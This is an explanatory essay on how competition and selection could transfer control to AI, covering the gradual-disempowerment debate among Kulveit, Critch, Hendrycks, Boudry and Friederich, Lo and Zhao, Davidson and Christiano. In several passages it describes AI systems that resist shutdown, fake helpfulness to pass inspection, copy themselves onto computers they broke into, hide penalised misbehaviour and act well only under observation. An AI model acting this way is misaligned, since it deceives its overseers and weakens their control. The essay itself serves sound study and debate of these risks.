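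The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems write, recommend and eventually consume much of what circulates, harmful ideas could spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later models' training data, and models from other companies could then easily be prompted to behave like Sydney. The authors say the harm was small. The example shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, though people also found Sydney interesting and did much of the spreading.

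### How losses in one area cause losses in another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can also work against people, even though one might hope that the state would protect people from the economy, or that public opinion would protect them from the state. Suppose a company replaces its workers and makes larger profits. It can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and some on shaping public opinion. The government now gets more revenue from companies like this one and less from taxes on wages, so it has more reason to listen to the company. If the government weakens the limits, the company can automate more and increase its profits further.

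Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed. But a government that once relied on their taxes would now be paying their living costs, which would give it power over them. Likewise, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would have to decide what counted as manipulative, and could use that authority to silence critics. Kulveit and colleagues think each such measure puts more strain on the institution that carries it out, though they don't conclude that the measures are useless.

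Some proponents think disaster by this route is quite likely. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity would gradually give up control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that by 2100 humanity will have lost much of what it values. These are personal judgements, and neither the Production Web nor the theory of gradual disempowerment provides a way to calculate them.

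### Failure, copying and anticipation

Competition could transfer control to AI in three ways. Institutions that don't delegate decisions to AI may fail, they may copy those that do, or leaders may delegate early because they expect their rivals to. All three increase the share of decisions that AI makes, but they work at different speeds, and different measures would slow them.

Failure is the easiest to calculate. Suppose again that AI-reliant companies start with 5 per cent of a sector's sales, and that they grow faster than the others by g a year, where g is the difference between the two groups' logarithmic growth rates. After t years, the ratio of their sales to everyone else's has risen from 1/19 to

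(1/19) × e^(gt).

At 95 per cent of sales, the ratio is 19. It reaches that level when e^(gt) = 19 × 19 = 361, so t = ln(361)/g, or about 5.9/g years.

If g is 0.10, the ratio rises by about 10.5 per cent a year and the takeover takes 59 years. In a sector with constant total sales, the other companies would lose about 95 per cent of their business over that time. If g is 0.50, the takeover takes 12 years.

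Copying makes this faster. The last column of the table shows the result if companies that don't rely on AI also start to do so at a rate of 5 per cent a year.

| Growth advantage of AI-reliant companies (g) | Years from 5% to 95% of sales, without copying | Years with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 26 |
| 0.17 (growth of 30% a year against 10%) | 35 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 12 | 9 |

Copying makes the biggest difference when the growth advantage is small. A modest advantage might take two generations to drive out the other companies, but managers can notice it and respond much sooner. The advantage may also increase as AI spreads, because automated companies prefer to trade with one another. If the advantage, g, started at 0.10 and doubled once AI-reliant companies had half the market, the takeover without copying would take 44 years, instead of the 59 it would take if g stayed at 0.10.

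The same mathematics describes many earlier changes in technology. Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, applied it to the American merchant fleet, where steamships grew from 1 per cent of tonnage in 1819 to more than 90 per cent by the 1920s, a g of roughly 0.07. Cars replaced horses within a few decades. But these figures measure the change in ships and vehicles, not in their owners. An owner could sell a sailing ship and buy a steamer, so the curve alone can't show whether the old companies failed or copied the new ones.

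That difference affects who is left to object. Owners who preferred human managers leave the sector if their companies fail, but if the companies copy their competitors, those owners remain and may support a rule that limits delegation for everyone. States rarely cease to exist, so copying is probably the main way competition changes them. In Critch's story, for example, some countries loosen their rules to keep up.

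Institutions can come to rely on AI before delegating to it has any proven advantage. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. For instance, a shipping company might stop training dispatchers because it expects AI to take over dispatch in five years. If the AI turns out to be mediocre, the company may have to use it anyway, because it has too few dispatchers left. Kulveit and colleagues also expect states to delegate early to gain an advantage in military affairs, economic planning and diplomacy.

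Expectations can even lead rivals to an outcome that neither wants. Suppose two states are deciding whether to let AI run their air defences, and that the outcomes are worth the following to each of them:

| | The other state holds back | The other state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state delegates** | 2 | 1 |

Both states do best if both hold back, but a state does worst if it alone holds back. If p is the probability that the other state will delegate, holding back is worth 3 − 3p on average and delegating is worth 2 − p. Delegating is therefore better when p is above one half. Two states that would both rather hold back may delegate because each expects the other to.

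In this case, a credible promise could be enough, because neither state wants to delegate if the other holds back. If delegating alone were worth 4, each state would gain by breaking its promise, so they would need inspections or penalties. The remedy therefore depends partly on whether institutions delegate because they fear their rivals or because delegating benefits them whatever their rivals do.

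### What the argument assumes

Competition transfers control in this way only if delegating decisions to AI gives institutions a lasting advantage and no authority can stop the process. The transfer leaves people worse off only if the delegated decisions also drift away from human interests.

Competition might not favour delegating every decision to AI. For it to do so, AI systems that act autonomously have to outperform systems that owners keep under direct control, a premise Mowshowitz makes explicit. Outperforming unaided people isn't enough, since a company can use AI throughout its business and still have people approve the important choices. Autonomous systems may not have this advantage at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents.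 As long as such teams perform best, competition favours keeping people involved.

The pressure also depends on how much harm a delay does. A shipping company that takes a day to quote a price may lose the customer. It probably loses very little by taking a week to approve the purchase of a ship, so its owners could go on making that decision themselves for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to become ineffective as AI work grows too fast, large and complex to follow. If so, the owners might keep approving purchases without being able to judge them.

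The growth calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. If g started at 0.10 but halved every ten years, AI-reliant companies would level off at about 18 per cent of sales and never reach 95 per cent. Nakicenovic found that where more than two technologies compete, the rising one usually reaches a limit before it takes the whole market, often as a newer one appears. This finding gives only limited reason to expect AI-reliant companies as a group to stop gaining share, because the newer competitor may well be a company with better AI.

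There is more disagreement about whether an authority would step in. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote for restrictions. Jedlička also points out that expectations can change events, as when fear that a bank will collapse causes a run that makes it collapse. Fear of disempowerment could similarly set off a political conflict long before people were powerless.

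Duvenaud expects opposition but doubts it would work. Politicians would promise to keep people in charge, then find that competition with other countries made the promise hard to keep. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might restrict protest to avoid collapse. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country which limited AI on its own could fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be in the countries where people had lost the most influence. They describe such limits as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

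This reply is most convincing for a country acting alone. It doesn't show that a group of large economies would fail, especially if they acted while they still depended on their workers and voters. Jedlička's criticism is fair in that the paper says much more about how people could lose influence than about how they might fight to keep it. But opposition would also have to succeed in time, and the calculations above show that a large growth advantage could leave only about a decade to do so.

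The assumption that decisions will drift from their original purpose is separate, because a system can make a decision without changing what the decision is for. Critics argue that human owners with well-aligned AI could keep the economy working for people. Proponents reply that people may gradually lose the ability to notice when it stops doing so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. A manager who has accepted a system's recommended routes for ten years may no longer be able to tell a good route from a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues don't treat this decline as inevitable, because they think better design and working practices could counteract it.

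Drift also has to become irreversible to count as permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. If the shipping companies could reopen their human dispatch offices at a price they were willing to pay, their loss of control would not be permanent, even if AI currently made every decision.

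## The view that selection among AI systems produces power-seekers

In the shipping example, competition put obedient AI systems in charge. Hendrycks thinks competition would also change the systems themselves. Developers and users keep and copy the AI systems that do best against rivals, and Hendrycks argues that deceiving people, resisting shutdown and gathering power all help a system do well. On this view, selection eventually produces systems that seek power, like the one that took over the hotels.

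### Why selfish systems might spread

Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases a system's own spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Flukes that do this leave more offspring, even though they don't plan it.

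An AI system could spread in a similar way just because it is hard to remove. Suppose two kinds of system do equally good work, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance. At each review, owners drop 20 per cent of the easy systems and 5 per cent of the entangled ones, then replace them with copies of whatever remains. The ratio of entangled to easy systems rises each time by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If entangled systems start at 1 per cent of the total, they become the majority after 27 reviews, which is a little over two years if reviews are monthly.

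Hendrycks expects other traits to spread too. A company may tell its system never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options, so it will tend to earn more. A system that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it. It can also pressure people to keep using it. Where buyers can't judge the work, a system that only appears useful sells as well as a useful one.

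The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to systems that can work out that power serves their goals. Selection could spread a habit of gathering resources even among systems that never worked this out, though whether such a habit amounts to a goal is a separate question. Hendrycks also doesn't have to assume that AI systems get their goals at random, but his argument does require that selfish traits give a system an advantage in the market where people choose which systems to use.

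Hendrycks's historical evidence mostly supports the premise about competition. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then turned to deep learning, which works better but is much harder to understand, and later to language models with abilities that nobody had predicted. At each step, they gave up some transparency for performance, but this loss of transparency doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

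Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals help others that are likely to return the favour, but an AI system far more capable than people would gain little from people's help. Hendrycks compares people to ravens, with which humans rarely cooperate. Animals also help their relatives, and similarly, AI systems would favour one another. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that don't, but a group of AI systems would have no reason to include people who added nothing to it.

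Most of these replies apply only once people have little left to offer. Until then, reciprocity could work, and Hendrycks grants that it might make sense with AI systems about as capable as humans. He also accepts that enough global coordination could stop the competition that drives selection.

### Selection by breeders

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, agree that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They point out that dogs meet them too, yet people have made many breeds meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between a broad meaning of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, and a narrower one, in which nobody with foresight does the selecting. They argue that the prediction that selfishness will spread relies on the narrower meaning.

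Boudry and Friederich base this on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is only marginally Darwinian on some of them. Companies borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent merge, and engineers sometimes replace a design entirely instead of making small changes to it. The dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is how far intelligent agents direct the process.

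Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so by this standard they are not fully domesticated. AI systems are more like dogs, in that people control how they reproduce. OpenAI's staff decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

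Owners could reverse the result of the calculation about entangled systems. If they noticed the problem and began dropping 25 per cent of the entangled systems at each review, while still dropping 20 per cent of the others, the entangled ones would slowly disappear. The outcome depends on what owners can see and what they want. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as some people have bred dogs for viciousness.

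Boudry and Friederich doubt that a competitive market could produce selfish AI systems without anyone wanting them, citing technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to predictions that competition would erode its standards.

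They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its workings are much harder to understand. But breeders got good results for centuries without knowing anything about genes, although their crops sometimes went wrong, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

The potato example shows that people can direct selection without understanding the mechanism, but it is less reassuring about deception. Growers learn that a potato is poisonous when people fall ill, and a plane crash is obvious. An AI system that misleads its owner in ways that increase sales may give no such warning, so the market could reward it for years.

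A system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich argue that only a system that was already selfish would do this, so selection can't explain the selfishness. For the explanation to be Darwinian, systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks, but it doesn't show that the systems would be safe. Training could produce the initial trait, as in the experiment where models learned to hide misbehaviour that researchers penalised. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out such scenarios, and deny only that natural selection would be responsible.

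Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be expected to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They disagree with him largely about whether AI will get into that situation.

### Reproduction without supervision

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and colleagues argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

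Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a computer simulation from the early 1990s in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody selected the programs for any purpose, but parasites still appeared. These were short programs that had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Tierra is good evidence that selfish traits can arise without intelligence or intent. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because programs in Tierra could spread without attracting customers.

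Müller and colleagues think several trends are moving AI towards an ecosystem. Developers already use evolutionary methods to search for better prompts and models, and researchers are working on agents that reward or deploy themselves. AI could also evolve faster than animals because a system can pass on what it has learned and improve its successors by design, whereas animals have to wait for useful mutations. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers recommend centralised, "absolute and complete" control over AI reproduction.

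Boudry argued in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this warning is overstated. In Boudry's view, selection alone doesn't make AI selfish, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong even while people are in control. Breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks, they should expect about 100 disasters. This is a serious problem for breeders, but it doesn't show that disastrous traits would spread. To spread, a trait would also have to help the system win customers or copy itself.

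Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers and installed copies of themselves there. This evidence is newer and stronger than the two conflicting replication studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed. Müller and colleagues say that these abilities did not evolve but make the move to an ecosystem possible. For evolution to follow, the copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherit, and survive for many generations on computers that somebody pays for. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without varying, so they don't evolve.

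The line between breeders and ecosystems is also unclear. A company could approve each new model but let its agents decide how many copies to run and which instructions to pass on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't act on the distinction without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system of agents around a model for its capacity to evolve.

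### From analogies to models

Examples from biology, such as dogs, potatoes and parasites, can support either side of the debate over whether selection among AI systems produces power-seekers. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who predicted catastrophe from AI had not formally modelled their argument, as climate scientists had. Economists have since modelled selection among AI systems, with conflicting results.

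Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes consider an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI in production, including the production of more AI. A machine could distort production in favour of machines like itself. For example, a factory's planning system might always order slightly more computing equipment than the factory needs, and the extra equipment might run more copies of the system. If buyers can't see this, the system may displace one that orders the right amount. Ely and Szentes find that when AI is not fully transparent, self-promoting machines upset any efficient market allocation, meaning one in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

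This supports Hendrycks's view that competition among firms doesn't automatically remove selfish systems. But that is a much weaker conclusion than that AI systems will take over. People can remain firmly in charge of an economy that is inefficient because it has a few too many data centres.

### How selection could favour helping people

Lo and Zhao reach a more hopeful result by adding shared failures. The AI systems in a lineage run on the same model and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault can stop all of them. The number affected could be large, since OpenAI was running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a failure, people decide which systems to restore. If they prefer systems that have helped them, being helpful makes a lineage more likely to survive.

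In the model, time passes in cycles of training and deployment. A system can spend all its resources on making more copies of itself, or give up a share c of them to help people. In each cycle, there is a probability p that a failure hits the whole lineage. People then restore a helpful system with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage also has some ability to restore itself, and h is the size of that ability relative to people's. If a fraction f of the lineage's systems help people, then apart from constants its long-run growth rate is

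p × ln(1 − s + h + (2s − 1)f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf).

The first term covers failures, when helping pays off, and the second covers normal cycles, when it is a cost. The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds. One cycle in which a lineage loses everything wipes out all its earlier gains. When s is above one half, the fraction that grows fastest is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

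with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

Suppose failures occur in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of a system's resources. If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, f is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent. A lineage that never helped would die out at the first failure, while one that always helped would fall behind in the 98 per cent of cycles without a failure. The table shows how the result changes when people make mistakes or the lineage can partly restore itself.

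| How accurately people reward help (s) | AI can't restore itself | AI's capacity is 10% of people's | AI's capacity is 20% of people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, selection favours giving no help if people's accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even if AI depends on them completely. It also favours giving no help once AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20 per cent of people's, however accurate people are. Both thresholds would change if failures were more common or helping took fewer resources.

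These figures leave out rewards in normal times, such as the money customers pay for a useful model. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours systems that always help if the extra reward for helping makes up for the resources it uses. With 90 per cent accuracy, if helping uses 10 per cent of a system's normal resources, a reward worth one eighth of those resources would be enough. This is arguably closer to how AI companies work today, since a model that customers dislike gets less computing capacity long before any disaster. Accuracy still matters, because customers can reward only the help they recognise.

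### Why the protection may erode

AI's dependence on people could fall in two ways. First, a lineage could invest in restoring itself. Lo and Zhao find that selection abruptly favours dropping help for people completely once a given investment in self-restoration protects the lineage more than the same investment in helping people. Second, the number of AI systems could outgrow people's capacity to restore them, even without any new invention. If AI's own restoration capacity per system starts at 5 per cent of people's, and the AI population doubles twice while people's total capacity stays the same, the figure reaches 20 per cent.

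Human vigilance could erode as well, since each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. If some people judge perfectly and the rest restore systems at random, then with the numbers above, about 71 per cent of people have to be vigilant before selection favours any help from AI. Below that level, vigilance takes effort without achieving anything, so it declines further. Lo and Zhao find that even if vigilant people get some extra personal benefit, vigilance can die out unless enough people practise it from the start.

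Lo and Zhao model vigilance as an inherited trait, which is odd because people could organise it. They acknowledge that real responses may depend on institutions that their model leaves out. A government, for example, could pay inspectors to check AI systems and charge everyone for it, as governments do with food safety. The free-rider problem would then become whether voters keep paying for inspectors during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

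The model also tests the idea that breeders can keep AI docile by refusing to copy bad systems. In one example, helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one system in ten, and a system that fails inspection loses a share of its copies. Helpful systems do best only when that share is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, systems that openly ignore people do best. Above it, systems that fake helpfulness do best, because inspectors sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake, while faking lets a system avoid punishment.

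So breeding can favour docility, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but harsher selection isn't always better, and the effects of selection may not last. Suppose people lose control over copying and treat all systems alike, and helping reduces a lineage's growth by 5 per cent per cycle. Over 50 cycles, which might fit into one human generation, the size of a lineage that always helps, relative to one that never helps, falls to about 8 per cent of what it was. In other simulations, where people still rewarded help to some extent, AI took 12 to 45 human generations to settle into its new behaviour.

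In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can also favour AI that helps people too little to stop the human population declining. This is because the model assumes that unhelpful AI activity harms people and that AI's influence grows with its numbers. AI that can't restore itself can't drive people to extinction in the model, because fewer people make fewer repairs and the next failures reduce AI's numbers. That protection disappears if AI can restore itself well enough. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random failures, people came out safely ahead within ten generations.

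### Why the models disagree

In both models, some AI systems multiply faster than others whether or not they want to, and AI's effect on people depends on how well people can tell good systems from bad ones. Ely and Szentes call this transparency, and Lo and Zhao call it targeting accuracy. If people in Lo and Zhao's model restored and rewarded systems at random, selection would favour systems that gave people no help, which is close to what Ely and Szentes find for opaque machines.

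The two models reach opposite main results because they add different assumptions. Ely and Szentes let machines influence the production of more machines, so a machine can promote itself from inside the economy. Lo and Zhao assume that AI needs people to restore it after a failure, and that people use this ability to reward help. Hendrycks's prediction fits a world where people can't judge AI systems or have nothing to offer them, while Boudry and Friederich's fits one where people can judge the systems and still decide which ones to copy.

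Nobody has fitted either model to data. Lo and Zhao say that the main quantities are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also define alignment by what a system does, and leave out systems that anticipate how people will select them and plan around it. Evidence from real AI development is thin and mixed. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's newer models fits the idea of breeders who notice a fault and correct it. But the newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, so the breeders may partly have selected for good behaviour under observation.

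## The view that competition alone would leave some humans in charge

The shipping companies' AI systems made every decision, but the owners still received the dividends. Some researchers think who receives the dividends matters more than who sets prices and plans routes. They argue that if AI systems do what their owners intend, most people will lose their jobs and much of their influence through competition, but the people who own and run the winning institutions will remain in charge.

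### Income, customers and leaders

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes this argument in what he calls a very rough response to Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that people will stop earning wages once AI does all their work, but he argues that humans will still own the factories, land and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners, and AI can invest it for them. Paying AI systems wages might not change much. Copies are cheap to make, so competition among them could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over at more than 50 per cent.

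Money also buys influence over culture. Even if AI systems wrote nearly everything, they would be writing for customers who could spend their money elsewhere. Davidson accepts that some AI content will exploit people's weaknesses, but expects the victims to do visibly badly and others to copy people who are flourishing. He doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to serve them. Davidson thinks this explains how ordinary citizens could lose power, but not how presidents and chief executives could. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, so perhaps only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop a race that threatened them all. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement could expect the others to retaliate, which makes cooperation easier. If alignment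 were solved, truthful AI advisers could also warn them where the race was heading. Davidson suggests that, at worst, leaders could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take charge of whatever those systems had won.

He also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss. People are often selfish or incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they could, so refusing to delegate to it could be a serious mistake. And because this kind of disempowerment would be gradual, people could study it as it developed and use AI to help them respond. That is less reassuring if Kulveit and colleagues are right that wages would rise before they collapsed, since the early signs would look like good news.

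Davidson guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He doesn't derive the figure from anything.

This view should not reassure most people. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) gives one reason to expect wealth to concentrate. Once AI lets everybody analyse the same public information, the money to act on it becomes the scarce resource, which favours large pools of capital. Investors might get the best returns by combining their capital and letting a few powerful agents, human or AI, make the decisions. So the pressure that concentrates wealth among a few people could also lead those people to delegate their decisions, possibly to AI.

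Davidson suggests that the state could spread the income more widely by taxing AI and giving everyone a sum of money that they must invest, letting them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on yearly government payments, though they would still depend on the government to leave their investments alone.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

In March 2021, Critch published the Production Web story, in which automated companies eventually use up what people need to live. Christiano responded by asking at what point in the story an aligned company would act against its shareholders. Like the companies in the story, an aligned company would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would reinvest heavily, but not why the proceeds would never reach its owners. If the AI systems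 could keep the factories supplied with electricity, they could put the same effort into supplying people with food and oxygen. An aligned AI chief executive could also tell the board what was going wrong.

Critch replied that the board would already have told the system to stop checking in so often, because meetings slowed the company down. The system might warn that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. The board would accept this because its competitors were doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they would fail to agree on it, and antitrust law might make agreement harder.

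Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, so small losses can add up, as in Alexander's long chain of companies. Christiano considers a system plainly misaligned if it keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board wants. Preventing this is a central aim of alignment research. The two therefore disagree partly about what "alignment" covers, but also about which problem is easier to fix. Christiano would fix the system, while Critch would put more effort into helping companies and states reach agreements, because he expects companies to work anyway on making AI do what they want.

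Christiano's question is a good one, because the Production Web story never identifies the decision by which an aligned company abandons its owners. But serving shareholders requires more than raising the share price. A factory can increase its profits by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining another company they own shares in. An AI system that maximised the share price would do what companies often reward today, but could still leave its owners worse off.

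### What it costs to stay in charge

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument use a simple model to explain why owners who insist on control might lose. Two groups of people compete using AI, and whichever has more power at the end of a week survives. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Group B gives its AI the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. This requirement rules out some of B's options, so A wins, though its people are no longer in charge.

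Critics reply that B's AI could compete in the same way as A's, without people approving every contract, and leave people to decide only what to do with the proceeds. B would have to keep its people alive, but that should be cheap in a much larger economy. A company might have to replace all its workers with cheaper machines to avoid bankruptcy, but it could still pay dividends to human owners.

Owners who spend some of their income lose some of their share of total wealth to those who reinvest nearly all of it, but Christiano argues that this happens very slowly. Suppose everyone earns the same return, and each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of that return they reinvest. The table shows what happens to an owner by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, if the average owner reinvests 99 per cent.

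| Share of returns reinvested | Owner's share of the economy, relative to the start | Owner's wealth, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

By Christiano's own rough estimate, the owner's share falls by about half in the first case. A patient owner keeps a substantial share either way. Someone who reinvests a quarter becomes ten times richer but loses nearly all influence over the economy, so staying in charge can require saving much more than living well does.

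If alignment isn't solved, it is harder for humans to stay in charge. Suppose the first group to finish takes everything, and group B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind group A to three months ahead. If alignment is already solved, B wins about half the time. If it isn't, B might spend an extra month on alignment for an even chance of solving it. B would then need a lead of more than a month, which it has in a third of cases, so it would win with aligned AI only one time in six.

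Much then depends on whether B pays this cost once or repeatedly. A one-off cost of 10 per cent leaves a company 10 per cent smaller than it would have been, however long the competition lasts. If alignment instead cut its annual growth rate by 2 percentage points, the company would be about 37 per cent of the size it would otherwise have reached after 50 years, and about 14 per cent after 100.

Davidson gives a reason to expect that aligning AI would be a one-off effort. Once AI systems are reasonably well aligned, millions of them could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, and each improvement would help with the next. Systems too badly aligned to help would probably pose a risk of deliberate takeover instead. He therefore doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for the decades that gradual disempowerment might take.

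Those who expect a recurring burden point to verification. Even if a new system is aligned, its owners have to check, and rivals who don't can deploy sooner. An obedient system might offer to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Some owners would accept. If they did so ten times and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35 per cent. Alignment might also get harder as systems became more capable and their work more complex.

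### Davidson's scenario against his own view

Davidson tries to build a plausible story in which everyone loses power even though AI systems don't seek it. In the story, about 20 companies in several rival blocs of countries develop leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt the models for customers. The systems are somewhat misaligned, but using them gives people a large competitive advantage.

People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide that it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own preferences, that AI deserves to succeed humanity, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them they are giving up their future. Developers stop offering truthful answers about this because those answers make their products look bad. People who see the problem use AI less and start fewer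 companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99 per cent of what they produce to their own ends.

In this story, hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to coordinate, not a few dozen. Countries also can't verify each other's AI. One country's system would need to inspect the other's training data and code, and the other country would refuse because it couldn't trust that system to keep its secrets. The leaders expect to go on living comfortably, so they have less reason to take risks to stop the process.

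Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Big cultural changes often happen as older generations die, a pattern that might not hold if people live much longer. AI also has to be accurate about things customers can check, and that accuracy might carry over to warnings about the future. Companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful models for their own use, even if they sold flattering ones.

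He also considers a scenario in which alignment is solved but companies choose not to sell truthful AI, then deceive themselves about the AI they use internally. This seems the most serious challenge to his argument, because it removes the advisers who were supposed to warn the leaders. But the scenario requires every important leader to go without an honest adviser, even though one could be built and would be extremely valuable to whoever had it.

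### Ownership without control

Owners might legally keep their property but lose the ability to use it as they want. Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Some successors of absolute monarchs became figureheads. Likewise, a few people might formally own a machine economy a thousand times larger than today's without understanding it or deciding anything in it.

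Unlike the people in Davidson's argument, who own the AI companies, the aristocrats mostly didn't own the new factories. Kings lost power to people with interests of their own, whereas aligned AI systems would have no interests to pursue against their owners. Both comparisons fit better if alignment is imperfect, or if owners come to rely on accounts of their business that they can't check.

Duvenaud expects people to live well for a long time before land or energy becomes scarce again. A government might then think it wasteful to reserve an acre for one family when the same resources could run millions of AI minds. But he concedes he has no decisive argument against people collecting a small income from the machine economy forever.

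AI systems might also come to own assets. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi discusses a future in which AI systems have property rights and do almost all the work, while people live off land and company shares. People wouldn't own the AI systems but could own the companies that make them.

Davidson doesn't see why competition alone would leave no humans in charge, since an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, without any supervision, and still keep the money. *How to Count AIs* offers a possible reason. The paper proposes "A-corps", companies that people own and AI systems run, so that people harmed by an AI agent have something to sue. An A-corp's owner could take out all its assets and close it. But if its AI managers had goals of their own and were running it well, the owner might prefer to pay them by letting them use some of the assets for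 those goals. If such companies outperformed the rest, others would have reason to copy them, and more wealth would pass to AI.

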